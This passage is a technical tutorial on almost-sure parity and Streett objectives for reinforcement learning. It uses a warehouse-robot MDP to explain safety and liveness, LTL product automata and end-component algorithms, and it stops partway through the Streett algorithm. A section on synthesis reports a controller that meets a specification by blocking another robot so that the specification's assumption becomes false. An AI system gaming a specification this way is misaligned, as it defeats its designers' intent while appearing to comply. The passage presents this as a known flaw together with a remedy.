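# Almost-sure parity and Streett objectives as specifications for reinforcement learning agents

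## Markov decision processes, safety, liveness and probability one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot's control program learns by trial and error which actions to take. Designers usually express the task as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step and tries to accumulate. Some tasks are hard to express this way because they consist of requirements over time, such as never doing one thing, continuing to do another, and eventually stopping a third. Parity and Streett objectives, which come from the theory of automata and of games on graphs, precisely express such requirements as conditions on the events that recur forever. An agent satisfies an objective almost surely if the condition holds with probability one. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, explain that objectives of this family arise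 as specifications for reactive systems, which go on responding to their surroundings and never deliver a final result.

### The model, and a robot with five states

The usual model of an agent whose actions have random outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. This distribution does not depend on earlier states or actions.

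The example throughout is a small warehouse robot that starts at a dock D and fetches things from a shelf S through a junction A. The warehouse also has an override station M and a pit P.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| D (dock) | go | moves to A |
| D | stay | remains at D |
| A (junction) | to dock | moves to D |
| A | long way | reaches S with probability 0.9, otherwise remains at A |
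| A | shortcut | reaches S with probability 0.99, falls into P with probability 0.01 |
| A | reset | moves to M |
| S (shelf) | back | moves to A |
| S | idle | remains at S |
| M (override station) | (only one) | moves to A |
| P (pit) | (only one) | remains at P forever |

A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has probability above zero. In one run, the agent starts at D, chooses "go", tries the long way twice at A because the first attempt fails, reaches S and heads back.

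A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it assigns a probability distribution over actions to every finite history, so its choices can be random and can depend on the whole past. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. A finite-memory policy also keeps one of finitely many memory values. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2013) describes a finite-memory policy as a machine with two functions, one that updates the memory after each action and the state it leads to, and one that picks the next action from the memory and the current state. To choose "reset" on the first visit to A and never again, the robot needs a single bit of memory. To choose it on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the robot needs a counter that grows without limit, so finite memory is not enough. Randomisation doesn't require memory, so a memoryless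 policy can still toss a coin at D to choose between "go" and "stay".

Texts on reinforcement learning often cover only memoryless policies. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for instance, defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the state.

Once the policy is fixed, the probability of a finite history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the robot always chooses "go" at D and "long way" at A, the chance that it reaches the shelf on exactly the second attempt is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. By a standard theorem of measure theory, these probabilities extend uniquely to a probability on sets of infinite runs. "The probability that the robot visits S infinitely often" therefore has a definite meaning, even though nobody will ever observe a complete run.

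In reinforcement learning the agent does not know the table above. It sees the state, acts, sees the next state and collects a reward. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives the common form of the goal, which is to maximise the expected discounted reward

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Discounting favours early reward and keeps the total finite. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and one a thousand steps away for less than a hundredth of one per cent. The total therefore depends mostly on the near future, whereas the requirements that follow concern what goes on happening forever.

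### Safety, liveness and runs without end

The distinction between safety and liveness comes from the study of programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties to be proved into safety properties (something will not happen) and liveness properties (something must happen). Earlier theory concerned whether a program could stop with a wrong answer and whether it stopped at all. Lamport later recalled that few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to terminate, so both notions needed a more general form.

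Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the ideas of safety and liveness precise. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite prefix with no continuation in the set, so a violation occurs at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in the set.

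The robot has four requirements:

1. It never enters P.
2. It visits D infinitely often.
3. It visits S infinitely often.
4. It visits M only finitely often.

"Never P" is a safety requirement, and the other three are liveness requirements. A robot that has not seen the dock for a million steps has not yet violated the second requirement, and one that has used the override station a million times may still stop using it. The fourth requirement allows visits to M, perhaps during a start-up phase, as long as they eventually stop.

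A deadline, such as visiting the shelf at least once in every hundred steps, is a safety requirement because a breach can be detected after a hundred steps, but it is too strict for this model. Suppose a robot keeps travelling between dock and shelf and never risks the shortcut. On each trip, the long way can fail a hundred times in a row. The probability is only $10^{-100}$, but over an endless series of trips such a streak will occur with probability one. The robot will therefore eventually break the deadline, though it can still visit the shelf infinitely often. However, requiring only infinitely many visits does not limit the length of any single wait.

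Most written requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $\Phi$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every sequence whose finite beginnings can all be continued to a sequence in $\Phi$. The liveness part contains $\Phi$ and every sequence outside the safety part, so the intersection of the two parts is $\Phi$. The second part is a liveness property because any finite beginning either has a continuation in $\Phi$ or has only continuations outside the safety part, and in both cases some continuation belongs to the liveness part.

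Their definition ranges over all sequences of states, including those the system cannot produce. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), which is also motivated by a robot that must patrol one place and recharge at another, defines liveness relative to a given graph, requiring every finite path in the graph to have a continuation that meets the objective. In our robot's model, nothing leads out of the pit, so a path that ends in P has no continuation that returns to the dock. By the relative definition, "D infinitely often" is therefore not a liveness requirement unless one removes the pit from the graph. For the same reason, "D infinitely often" implies "never P", but "never P" is still worth stating separately because it is the only one of the four requirements whose breach an observer can detect at a definite moment.

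### Four meanings of "the agent satisfies the requirement"

When outcomes depend on chance, the claim that an agent can meet an objective is ambiguous. In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman distinguish three strengths of this claim for games against an opponent, and the definitions also apply to an MDP, which has no opponent. Satisfaction is sure if some policy meets the objective on every possible run. It is almost sure if some policy meets the objective with probability one. It is limit-sure if for every $\varepsilon>0$ some policy, which may depend on $\varepsilon$, meets the objective with probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Threshold satisfaction is weaker still and requires only a fixed probability, such as 0.99.

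If a fair coin is tossed forever, the objective "heads at least once" holds almost surely but not surely. It does not hold surely because the run with tails at every toss is possible, since each of its steps has probability one half. But that run has probability at most $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, hence zero, so the objective holds almost surely. The objective "heads infinitely often" also holds almost surely but not surely. It fails only if, after some toss, all later tosses are tails. For any given toss this has probability zero, and a countable union of events of probability zero also has probability zero.

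A person who stops after ten tosses sees heads at least once with probability $1-2^{-10}$, about 0.999, which meets a threshold of 0.99 but is less than one. Now suppose the person must choose the number of tosses in advance. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some number of tosses makes the probability of heads at least $1-\varepsilon$, but no number makes it exactly one, so heads is limit-sure but not almost sure.

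In a finite MDP that last gap does not arise for the objectives at issue here. The agent is free to go on forever, and, as *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains, an optimal policy exists for every parity objective, so if the best achievable probability is one, some single policy achieves it. The gap opens when there is an adversary. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, describe two robots that want to get one of them through a guarded door. In each round the guard scans one robot. A robot that crosses alone gets through if the guard is scanning the other one, and if the guard catches it the team may try again. If both cross at once they break in the doorway. The robots cannot coordinate their coin tosses, so let each cross with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. A round then ends in success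 with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and in breakage with probability $\varepsilon^2$, and otherwise nothing changes. The overall chance of success is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^2}=1-\varepsilon .$$

They can push it as close to one as they like, but at $\varepsilon=0$ neither robot ever moves.

In an MDP, a specification can be satisfiable almost surely but not surely, as the warehouse robot shows. Only two actions at the junction can lead to the shelf. If a policy ever gives the shortcut a positive probability, some possible run ends in the pit. Otherwise, in some possible run the long way fails at every attempt and the robot never reaches the shelf. So no policy meets the four requirements surely. But the run with endless failures has probability zero, so it is no more a reason to reject every policy than the possibility of endless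 tails is a reason to reject the coin. De Alfaro and colleagues explain the practical difference in terms of waiting time. An agent that can surely reach a target can guarantee a fixed bound on the number of steps, while one that can reach it only almost surely can bound only the expected number. The long way takes 1.11 attempts on average, with no maximum.

A probability threshold can be too lenient. A robot that takes the shortcut on its first trip and the long way afterwards stays out of the pit with probability 0.99, so it satisfies a threshold of 0.99 for "never P". A robot that takes the shortcut on every trip is more likely than not to be in the pit after 69 trips, and over an endless run it falls in with probability one, as it would with any constant positive risk per trip.

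### Why the distinction vanishes for safety

The run in which the long way always fails has probability zero because violating the objective takes infinitely many unlucky steps. A safety requirement, however, can be violated in finitely many steps. If a policy has a possible run that violates the requirement, then by definition some finite prefix of that run already shows the violation. The prefix has positive probability because its probability is a product of finitely many positive factors. Every continuation of the prefix also violates the requirement, so the policy fails with positive probability. Therefore, a policy that satisfies a safety requirement almost surely also satisfies it surely. If a robot satisfies all four of its requirements with probability one, no possible run, even one with probability zero, enters the pit.

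Limit-sure satisfaction is also equivalent to sure satisfaction when the MDP is finite and the requirement is to avoid a set of bad states. Suppose that from some state no policy surely avoids them. Then, whatever the agent chooses, some possible outcome brings it a step nearer to a bad state, and it can reach one in at most $n$ such steps, where $n$ is the number of states. If $p$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the model, each of these outcomes has probability at least $p$, so every policy fails with probability at least $p^n$. Success probabilities from that state therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to one, as limit-sure satisfaction requires. Doyen and colleagues note that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide for safety in MDPs, and they use the smallest probability in a similar way to prove the corresponding result for a related property.

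Because of the collapse, any nonzero probability of failure violates a safety requirement. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability one in a million, on a single visit to the junction, fails "never P" with probability $10^{-8}$. By the strict definition, this policy violates the requirement, though few engineers would worry about so small a probability.

### One policy for all four requirements

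If one policy meets each of several requirements almost surely, it also meets all of them together almost surely, because the exceptions to each have probability zero and so does their union. Chatterjee and Piterman (2019), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, list this among the combinations that need no new method. The same does not hold for thresholds below one, since four requirements that each hold with probability 0.99 may hold together with probability only 0.96.

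A single policy must meet all the requirements. A robot that stays at the dock forever meets every requirement except the visits to the shelf, and one that takes the long way to the shelf and idles there meets every requirement except the return to the dock. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds*, use the term "conjunctive query" for the question of whether one policy ensures all of several given objectives with probability one.

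A reader can settle that by inspection for five states, but a model with many thousands of states requires an algorithm. A learning agent also doesn't start with the table. It forms estimates from a finite number of trials, and the policy it learns from them may be slightly wrong. We therefore need to find out whether all four requirements can hold with probability one, and whether the robot's learned policy still achieves this.

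## Parity and Streett objectives as a specification language

To decide whether one policy can meet all of the robot's requirements, an algorithm needs them in a common mathematical form. Three of the four requirements concern places that the robot must keep returning to or must eventually stop visiting. The standard definitions of parity and Streett objectives therefore depend only on the set $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$ of states that a run $\rho$ visits infinitely often. This set is never empty because the MDP has finitely many states.

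### Conditions on the states that recur

| Objective | What the designer supplies | Condition on the run $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | a target set $T$ | $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\cap T\neq\emptyset$ |
| co-Büchi | a bad set $B$ | $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\cap B=\emptyset$ |
| parity | a priority $p(s)\in\{0,1,2,\dots\}$ for each state $s$ | $\max\{p(s): s\in\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\}$ is even |
| Streett | pairs $(L_1,U_1),\dots,(L_k,U_k)$ of sets of states | for every $i$, $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\cap L_i=\emptyset$ or $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\cap U_i\neq\emptyset$ |
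| Rabin | pairs of the same kind | for some $i$, $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\cap L_i\neq\emptyset$ and $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\cap U_i=\emptyset$ |

A Streett pair requires any run that visits $L$ infinitely often to also visit $U$ infinitely often. A Rabin objective holds exactly when the Streett objective with the same pairs fails.

*Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) requires the smallest recurring priority to be even, rather than the largest. Subtracting every priority from an even number at least as large as all of them converts between the two conventions, because it reverses the order and preserves parity.

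A Büchi objective is a parity objective with priorities 1 and 2, and a co-Büchi objective is one with priorities 0 and 1. The robot's requirements become four priority functions:

| Requirement | D | A | S | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D infinitely often | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S infinitely often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| M only finitely often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

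If the robot uses the override station once and then shuttles between dock and shelf forever, the recurring states are D, A and S. The largest recurring priorities in the four rows are 0, 2, 2 and 0, which are all even, so all four objectives hold. If the robot instead idles at the shelf forever, only S recurs. The largest recurring priority in the second row is then 1, which is odd, so that objective fails.

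The first row works only because the pit has no exit. Adding or removing a finite beginning doesn't change whether a run satisfies any of these objectives, so none of them can express "never" for a place that the robot could enter and leave. For such a place, the designer has to change the model so that the first visit leads to a permanent failure state. But Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, argue that specifications unaffected by added beginnings suit agents that learn over a single lifetime without resets.

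With more than two priorities, a parity objective can express ranked exceptions. Suppose the robot may keep using the override station forever as long as it also keeps reporting to the dock, but the pit is never acceptable. We can express this by assigning priority 0 to A and S, 1 to M, 2 to D and 3 to P. A run that alternates between A and M forever fails because its largest recurring priority is 1. If the run also keeps returning to D, its largest recurring priority is 2 and it satisfies the objective. A run that keeps visiting P fails regardless of what else it visits, because 3 is the highest priority.

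### From parity to Streett and back

Every parity objective is also a Streett objective. For each odd priority $o$ in use, form the pair

$$L_o=\{s: p(s)=o\},\qquad U_o=\{s: p(s)\text{ is even and } p(s)>o\}.$$

For a given run, let $m$ be the largest priority that recurs. If $m$ is even, any odd priority $o$ that recurs is less than $m$, so the recurring states of priority $m$ belong to $U_o$ and the pair for $o$ holds. If $m$ is odd, states in $L_m$ recur but no state of larger priority does, so the pair for $m$ fails. The run therefore meets the parity objective exactly when it meets every pair. In the example with ranked exceptions, the pairs are $(\{M\},\{D\})$ and $(\{P\},\emptyset)$.

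A Streett objective is already a list of conditions that must all hold, so one joins several parity objectives by joining their lists. The number of pairs is the total number of odd priorities. The robot's four requirements become a single Streett objective with four pairs:

$$(\{P\},\emptyset),\quad(\{A,S,M,P\},\{D\}),\quad(\{D,A,M,P\},\{S\}),\quad(\{M\},\emptyset).$$

For a Büchi objective, Chatterjee and colleagues put all states into $L$. The result is the same, because a run that stops visiting the target must keep visiting other states.

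Conversely, a single Streett pair is a parity objective with three priorities, as *Parameterized complexity of games with monotonically ordered ω-regular objectives* (2017) notes. States in $U$ get priority 2, the remaining states in $L$ get 1 and all others get 0. A Streett objective is thus a conjunction of small parity objectives, but merging them into one parity objective adds states. In *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, Doyen and Guha (2026) compare two ways of merging two parity objectives with highest priorities $d_1$ and $d_2$. The usual way converts them to $k=O(d_1+d_2)$ Streett pairs and multiplies the number of states by a factor of order $k^k$, where $k^k$ is ten billion for ten pairs.

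Their own construction is more efficient. For each even priority of the first objective, it keeps a register with the largest priority of the second objective since the last visit to that even priority. If the first objective is "D infinitely often" and the second is "S infinitely often", one register is enough, and it records whether the robot has visited the shelf since it last left the dock. The formula gives the dock a new priority of 6 if the robot has visited the shelf and 5 if it has not, and gives every other place 3. (The first arrival at the dock may get a different priority because the register has no history yet, but a single visit does not affect which priorities recur.) The largest recurring priority is 6 exactly when the robot keeps visiting both places.

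In general the factor is $\sqrt{\min(d_1^{d_2},d_2^{d_1})}$, and the merged objective has $O(d_1d_2)$ priorities. The factor is polynomial if either objective has a fixed number of priorities, but every construction grows exponentially in some cases.

Games against an opponent show the same gap. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) lists games with a conjunction of parity objectives, commonly called generalized parity games, as coNP-complete, whereas a game with one parity objective is in both NP and coNP. For Streett objectives in MDPs, Chatterjee and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that work on the pairs directly, so there is no reason to merge them. The algorithms search for good end components, which are regions where the agent can stay forever and satisfy every pair.

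### What combines at probability one

If a policy meets each of several objectives with probability one, it also meets all of them together with probability one, because the union of exceptions that each have probability zero also has probability zero. The converse also holds, because a run that meets the conjunction meets every objective in it. A designer can therefore write requirements separately and add new ones without adjusting any probabilities, though there may be no policy that meets the longer list.

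When the thresholds are below one, the failure probabilities of separate requirements can add up. Suppose the robot starts by drawing a number from 1 to 10 at random. On a 1 it stays at the dock forever, on a 2 it takes the long way to the shelf and stays there, and on any other number it shuttles between the two. It visits each place infinitely often with probability 0.9, but visits both infinitely often with probability only 0.8. A better policy exists in this warehouse. But if a faulty door shut the robot in at the dock with probability 0.1 and at the shelf with probability 0.1, no policy could raise the 0.8, even though each requirement alone would pass a threshold of 0.9.

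The rule covers "and" but not "or", and each Streett pair contains an "or": either $L$ stops recurring or $U$ recurs. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the dock, then stays there forever on heads and shuttles on tails. The pair $(\{A\},\{S\})$ holds with probability one, but "A only finitely often" and "S infinitely often" each have probability one half. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that an algorithm may treat the alternatives separately on an ordinary graph but not in an MDP, where it has to handle each pair as a whole.

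### Temporal logic and the product MDP

Some requirements depend on the order of events, and no assignment of priorities to the five places can express them. Suppose the robot picks up an item whenever it visits the shelf and must eventually bring it to the dock. The pair $(\{S\},\{D\})$ nearly expresses this requirement, but it also accepts a run in which the robot picks up one item and then moves between A and M forever without delivering it.

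Designers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas describe an infinite sequence of sets of propositions, the basic statements that are true at each step. A labelling function supplies these sets by assigning to each state the propositions that hold there. Here D has the label "dock", S "shelf", M "override" and P "pit", and A has no label. Besides "and", "or", "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\to$), LTL has four main temporal operators:

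- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

The robot's original four requirements are

$$\mathsf{G}\neg\text{pit}\;\wedge\;\mathsf{GF}\,\text{dock}\;\wedge\;\mathsf{GF}\,\text{shelf}\;\wedge\;\mathsf{FG}\neg\text{override},$$

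and the delivery requirement is $\mathsf{G}(\text{shelf}\to\mathsf{F}\,\text{dock})$.

An automaton turns a formula back into a condition on recurring states. It reads the labels one step at a time, and its state records the part of the history that the formula depends on. Two states are enough for deliveries, "clear" and "owing", and the automaton starts in "clear". The label "shelf" moves it to "owing", "dock" moves it to "clear", and any other label leaves its state unchanged. A run delivers every item exactly when the automaton visits "clear" infinitely often, so "clear" gets priority 2 and "owing" gets priority 1.

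The states of the product MDP are pairs $(s,q)$ of a place and an automaton state. When the robot takes action $a$ in $(s,q)$, the product moves to $(s',q')$ with the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, where $q'$ is the state that the automaton enters from $q$ on reading the label of $s'$. From $(D,\text{clear})$ the robot can reach eight of the ten possible pairs. The junction appears twice, as $(A,\text{clear})$ and $(A,\text{owing})$, so a memoryless policy on the product can send the robot to the shelf when it is empty and to the dock when it is loaded. With several automata, the numbers of states multiply, while the numbers of Streett pairs only add.

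The automaton's moves must not depend on guesses about the future. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it, and *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) builds its automata with a tool called Spot. But such an automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that it offers several moves on the same label and accepts if some series of choices succeeds. In the product, the policy must make those choices before it knows the random outcomes they depend on. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two labels, g and b, and the property "infinitely many g's or infinitely many b's". Every infinite sequence satisfies this property, so the correct probability is 1. The product with a deterministic automaton yields this value, but the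 product with one nondeterministic automaton yields 0.

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula; $\mathsf{FG}\neg\text{override}$ is a standard counterexample. Deterministic automata with parity, Rabin or Streett conditions can, and this is the main reason why these objectives serve as a general specification language. (Researchers have also designed automata with restricted guessing for use in learning.)

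### Meeting a condition by preventing it

In the product, a robot that falls into the pit empty-handed meets the delivery requirement because it stays in $(P,\text{clear})$ forever and never again picks up an item to deliver. Every Streett pair of the form "if requests recur, grants recur" has the same weakness, since a policy can satisfy it by granting requests or by preventing them. Such pairs are common because, as Hahn and colleagues note, each strong fairness requirement produces one.

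Synthesis tools, which construct controllers automatically from specifications, can satisfy an implication by making its assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells. The specification is that if the other robot keeps visiting the upper right and lower left corners, the controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. Each must pass through the middle cells, where it can block the other. The tool slugs produced a controller that waits for the other robot to move up, drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification holds.

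As a remedy, Majumdar and colleagues add a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that after every finite history the other robot still has some way to meet its own recurring goals. With their algorithm, the controlled robot lets the other one pass, and both keep reaching their corners. The algorithm uses four nested loops instead of the usual three, but its asymptotic running time is still quadratic. No extra Streett pair can express the new condition in a game, because the condition depends on what could still have happened, not just on the run that occurred. Two systems can therefore share a run while only one of them satisfies the condition.

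In an MDP an extra pair can do so, provided that the model itself generates the requests. A finite-memory policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, in which requests recur with probability one if and only if a request remains possible from every reachable state. When this condition holds, the probability of a request within some fixed number of steps never drops below a positive constant, which guarantees the recurrence. The designer can therefore add "requests recur" as a separate Büchi objective. The robot's third requirement already has this effect, since a robot that must keep visiting the shelf cannot avoid deliveries by staying at the dock.

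The addition is too strong where requests may legitimately stop, for instance because the customers have left permanently. It also gives no protection if the model omits the behaviour of the people making the requests.

### Requirements without deadlines

A Büchi objective allows the robot to return to the shelf after one hour, then two, then four, and so on. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, study a stricter version that rules this out without setting a deadline. The finitary parity objective holds if, from some point on, the number of steps from each visit to an odd priority until a larger even priority appears stays below some bound. The bound can be any number and can differ between runs. The finitary Streett objective bounds the number of steps from each visit to $L$ until the next visit to $U$ in the same way.

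Finitary objectives are hard to meet when outcomes are random. The analysis by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn implies that an agent in an MDP can meet a finitary objective with probability one only if it can reach, with probability one, states from which it can meet the objective surely, as if an opponent chose the random outcomes. Brihaye and colleagues give a three-state Markov chain in which every run meets a parity objective, but the finitary version of that objective has probability zero. After each request, the answer arrives with probability one half per step, so waits longer than any given bound keep occurring.

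The warehouse has the same difficulty. Streaks of failures on the long way repeatedly exceed every fixed bound, including the deadline of a hundred steps, and a policy that relies on the shortcut instead ends in the pit. So no policy satisfies the finitary version of "dock and shelf infinitely often" with positive probability.

The language can still express a specific deadline. Brihaye and colleagues add to each state a step counter and the most important priority seen since the count began. Requiring that the count never runs out is then a safety objective, and requiring that it runs out only finitely often is a co-Büchi objective. In the warehouse, neither is attainable alongside endless trips, so the designer has to settle for limiting how often the count runs out. In the long run, about one in a thousand trips by the long way needs more than three attempts. An upper limit on that fraction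 is a useful requirement, but it is not a parity or Streett objective.

### Misread formulas and wrong labels

An algorithm that solves the MDP exactly solves it for the formula as written. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL. Their main surveys covered 57 students in a university course, 11 students from a later run of the course, and 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods, who had previous exposure to LTL.

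| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English, wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL, wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and the most common mistake in writing was to leave out a $\mathsf{G}$. In the robot's specification, this mistake would turn $\mathsf{FG}\neg\text{override}$ into $\mathsf{F}\neg\text{override}$. That formula is true as soon as the robot is anywhere other than the override station, so it holds at the first step. The error rates are probably higher than in everyday specifications, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed many misconceptions in an earlier round. They also attribute 18 of the 2021 students' answers to another reasonable reading of the English. Still, more than a quarter of the researchers' formulas were wrong.

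Language models can write the formulas instead, but they also make errors. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software projects five times each. The best model, GPT 5.2, was correct on 83 per cent of single attempts. Only 17 per cent of translations were correct for one of the hardest requirements, which allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Many formulas had the form "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which does not forbid an override when one of the conditions holds.

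Bayat and colleagues tested models on 1,475 formulas, many of them far more complex. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 got 68 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 63 per cent, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Newer models may do better. As a safeguard, their system uses fixed rules to translate each formula back into English, and computes a controller only after the user confirms the translation.

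Even a correct formula constrains only labels. If the robot's software assigns the label "shelf" whenever the camera sees the shelf, and the camera can see it from the junction, a robot that never leaves the junction satisfies $\mathsf{GF}\,\text{shelf}$. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, badly formulated propositions were among the most frequent errors. Bayat and colleagues used placeholders for the propositions, so their figures exclude mistakes about what a proposition means.

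Rare sensor errors can be just as damaging, because the objectives depend on what recurs, not how often. Suppose the sensor mistakenly reports "dock" with probability one in a million at each step, independently. These mistakes almost surely recur infinitely often, so the labels satisfy $\mathsf{GF}\,\text{dock}$ even if the robot never returns to the dock. Mistaken reports of "override" at the same rate make $\mathsf{FG}\neg\text{override}$ fail with probability one, even if the robot never goes near the station.

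## End components and when probability one is attainable

A Streett objective depends only on the states that a run visits infinitely often, so an algorithm must find the sets of states that an agent can keep visiting forever. In an MDP, these are the state sets of end components. An end component consists of a set of states and, for each state, at least one action. These actions never take the agent outside the set, and they can take it from any state in the set to any other.

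The robot's dock with the action "stay" is an end component. So is the pair of dock and junction with "go" and "to dock", and the pair of junction and shelf with "long way" and "back". A failed attempt at the long way leaves the robot at the junction, which is still in the set. The junction by itself is not an end component, because every action there can take the robot somewhere else. The shortcut belongs to no end component, because it can drop the robot into the pit, and the pit has no way out.

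If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, because none of its actions leads out of it and the agent can cross from one part to the other through the shared state. Every end component therefore lies in exactly one maximal end component, meaning one that no other end component contains, and maximal end components never overlap. In the robot's model, the maximal end components are {D, A, S, M}, with every action except the shortcut, and {P}.

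There are at most as many maximal end components as states, but the total number of end components can be exponential in the number of states. In the warehouse, ten different sets of places form end components. A junction with $k$ side rooms has at least $2^k-1$ end components, because the robot can stay within the junction and any nonempty selection of rooms.

A simple algorithm finds the maximal end components by splitting the model's graph into strongly connected components, the largest sets in which every state can reach every other. It deletes each action that can leave its component, along with any state that has no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. In the warehouse, the first split gives {D, A, S, M} and {P}. The shortcut can lead from {D, A, S, M} to {P}, so the algorithm deletes it, and the next split changes nothing.

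### Where every run settles

Luca de Alfaro proved in his 1997 doctoral thesis that, under any policy, the states and actions a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability one. This holds even for randomized policies with unlimited memory.

Suppose that an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $t$ with probability $p>0$, whatever happened before. The chance that $N$ uses in a row all fail to lead to $t$ is then $(1-p)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. So if a run uses $a$ in $s$ infinitely often, it almost surely visits $t$ infinitely often too. The model has only finitely many combinations of state, action and outcome, so with probability one this holds for all of them at once, and no recurring action has an outcome outside the recurring states.

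For the second part, once the run has taken every non-recurring action for the last time, it moves between the recurring states using only recurring actions. It keeps returning to each of these states, so those actions must connect any one of them to any other.

A policy that takes the shortcut on the $j$-th trip with probability $2^{-j}$ gives the robot a good chance of never falling into the pit, because the risks shrink so fast. But the robot then almost surely takes the shortcut only finitely many times, as the theorem requires. If a policy used the shortcut infinitely often, the robot would fall into the pit with probability one, and from there it could not take the shortcut again.

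A good end component is one that contains a state of $U_i$ whenever it contains a state of $L_i$, for every Streett pair $(L_i,U_i)$. A run that visits all of its states infinitely often, and no others infinitely often, satisfies the objective. Let $W$ be the union of all good end components. If some policy meets the objective with probability one, its runs almost surely settle into good end components, so they reach $W$. Conversely, an agent that can reach $W$ with probability one can then stay in a good end component and visit all of its states forever, for instance by choosing at random among the component's actions. Deciding whether probability one is attainable therefore takes two steps:

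1. Find the good end components.
2. Compute the states from which the agent can reach their union with probability one.

These are the winning states.

### Reaching a set with probability one

In the second step, the algorithm starts from the whole model and deletes every state from which no sequence of remaining actions can lead to $W$. It then deletes every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats both deletions until nothing changes.

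Every deleted state is losing, because the first ones deleted have no route to $W$ and any later one has routes only through actions that might lead to a losing state. Each surviving state has a route to $W$ of at most $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states, and no surviving action leads to a deleted state. From any surviving state, an agent that picks surviving actions at random therefore reaches $W$ within $n$ steps with probability at least some $c>0$. The probability of missing $W$ for $j$ such periods in a row is at most $(1-c)^j$, so the agent reaches $W$ almost surely and every surviving state is winning.

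Suppose the warehouse also has an entrance E, where the only action is a jump that lands on the dock with probability 0.99 and in the pit with probability 0.01. The algorithm deletes the pit, then the jump, then E. Now add a ramp at E that takes the robot to the dock with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it at E. The robot needs a hundred attempts on average, but it reaches the dock with probability one if it keeps trying the ramp, so E is now a winning state.

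### The Streett algorithm

An MDP may have exponentially many end components, so examining all of them to find the good ones would be impractical. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) describes a basic algorithm that examines only maximal end components and shrinks them where necessary. The full algorithm is as follows.

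1. Decompose the MDP into maximal end components and put them on a list.
2. Take a component $X$ off the list. For each pair $(L_i,U_i)$, check whether $X$ contains states of $L_i$ but none of $U_i$. If so, mark those states of $L_i$ as bad.
3. If $X$ has no bad states, record it as good and go to step 6.
4. Otherwise delete the bad states from $X$. Then delete every action that might lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left, until nothing changes.
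5. Decompose what remains of $X$ into maximal end components and add them to the list.
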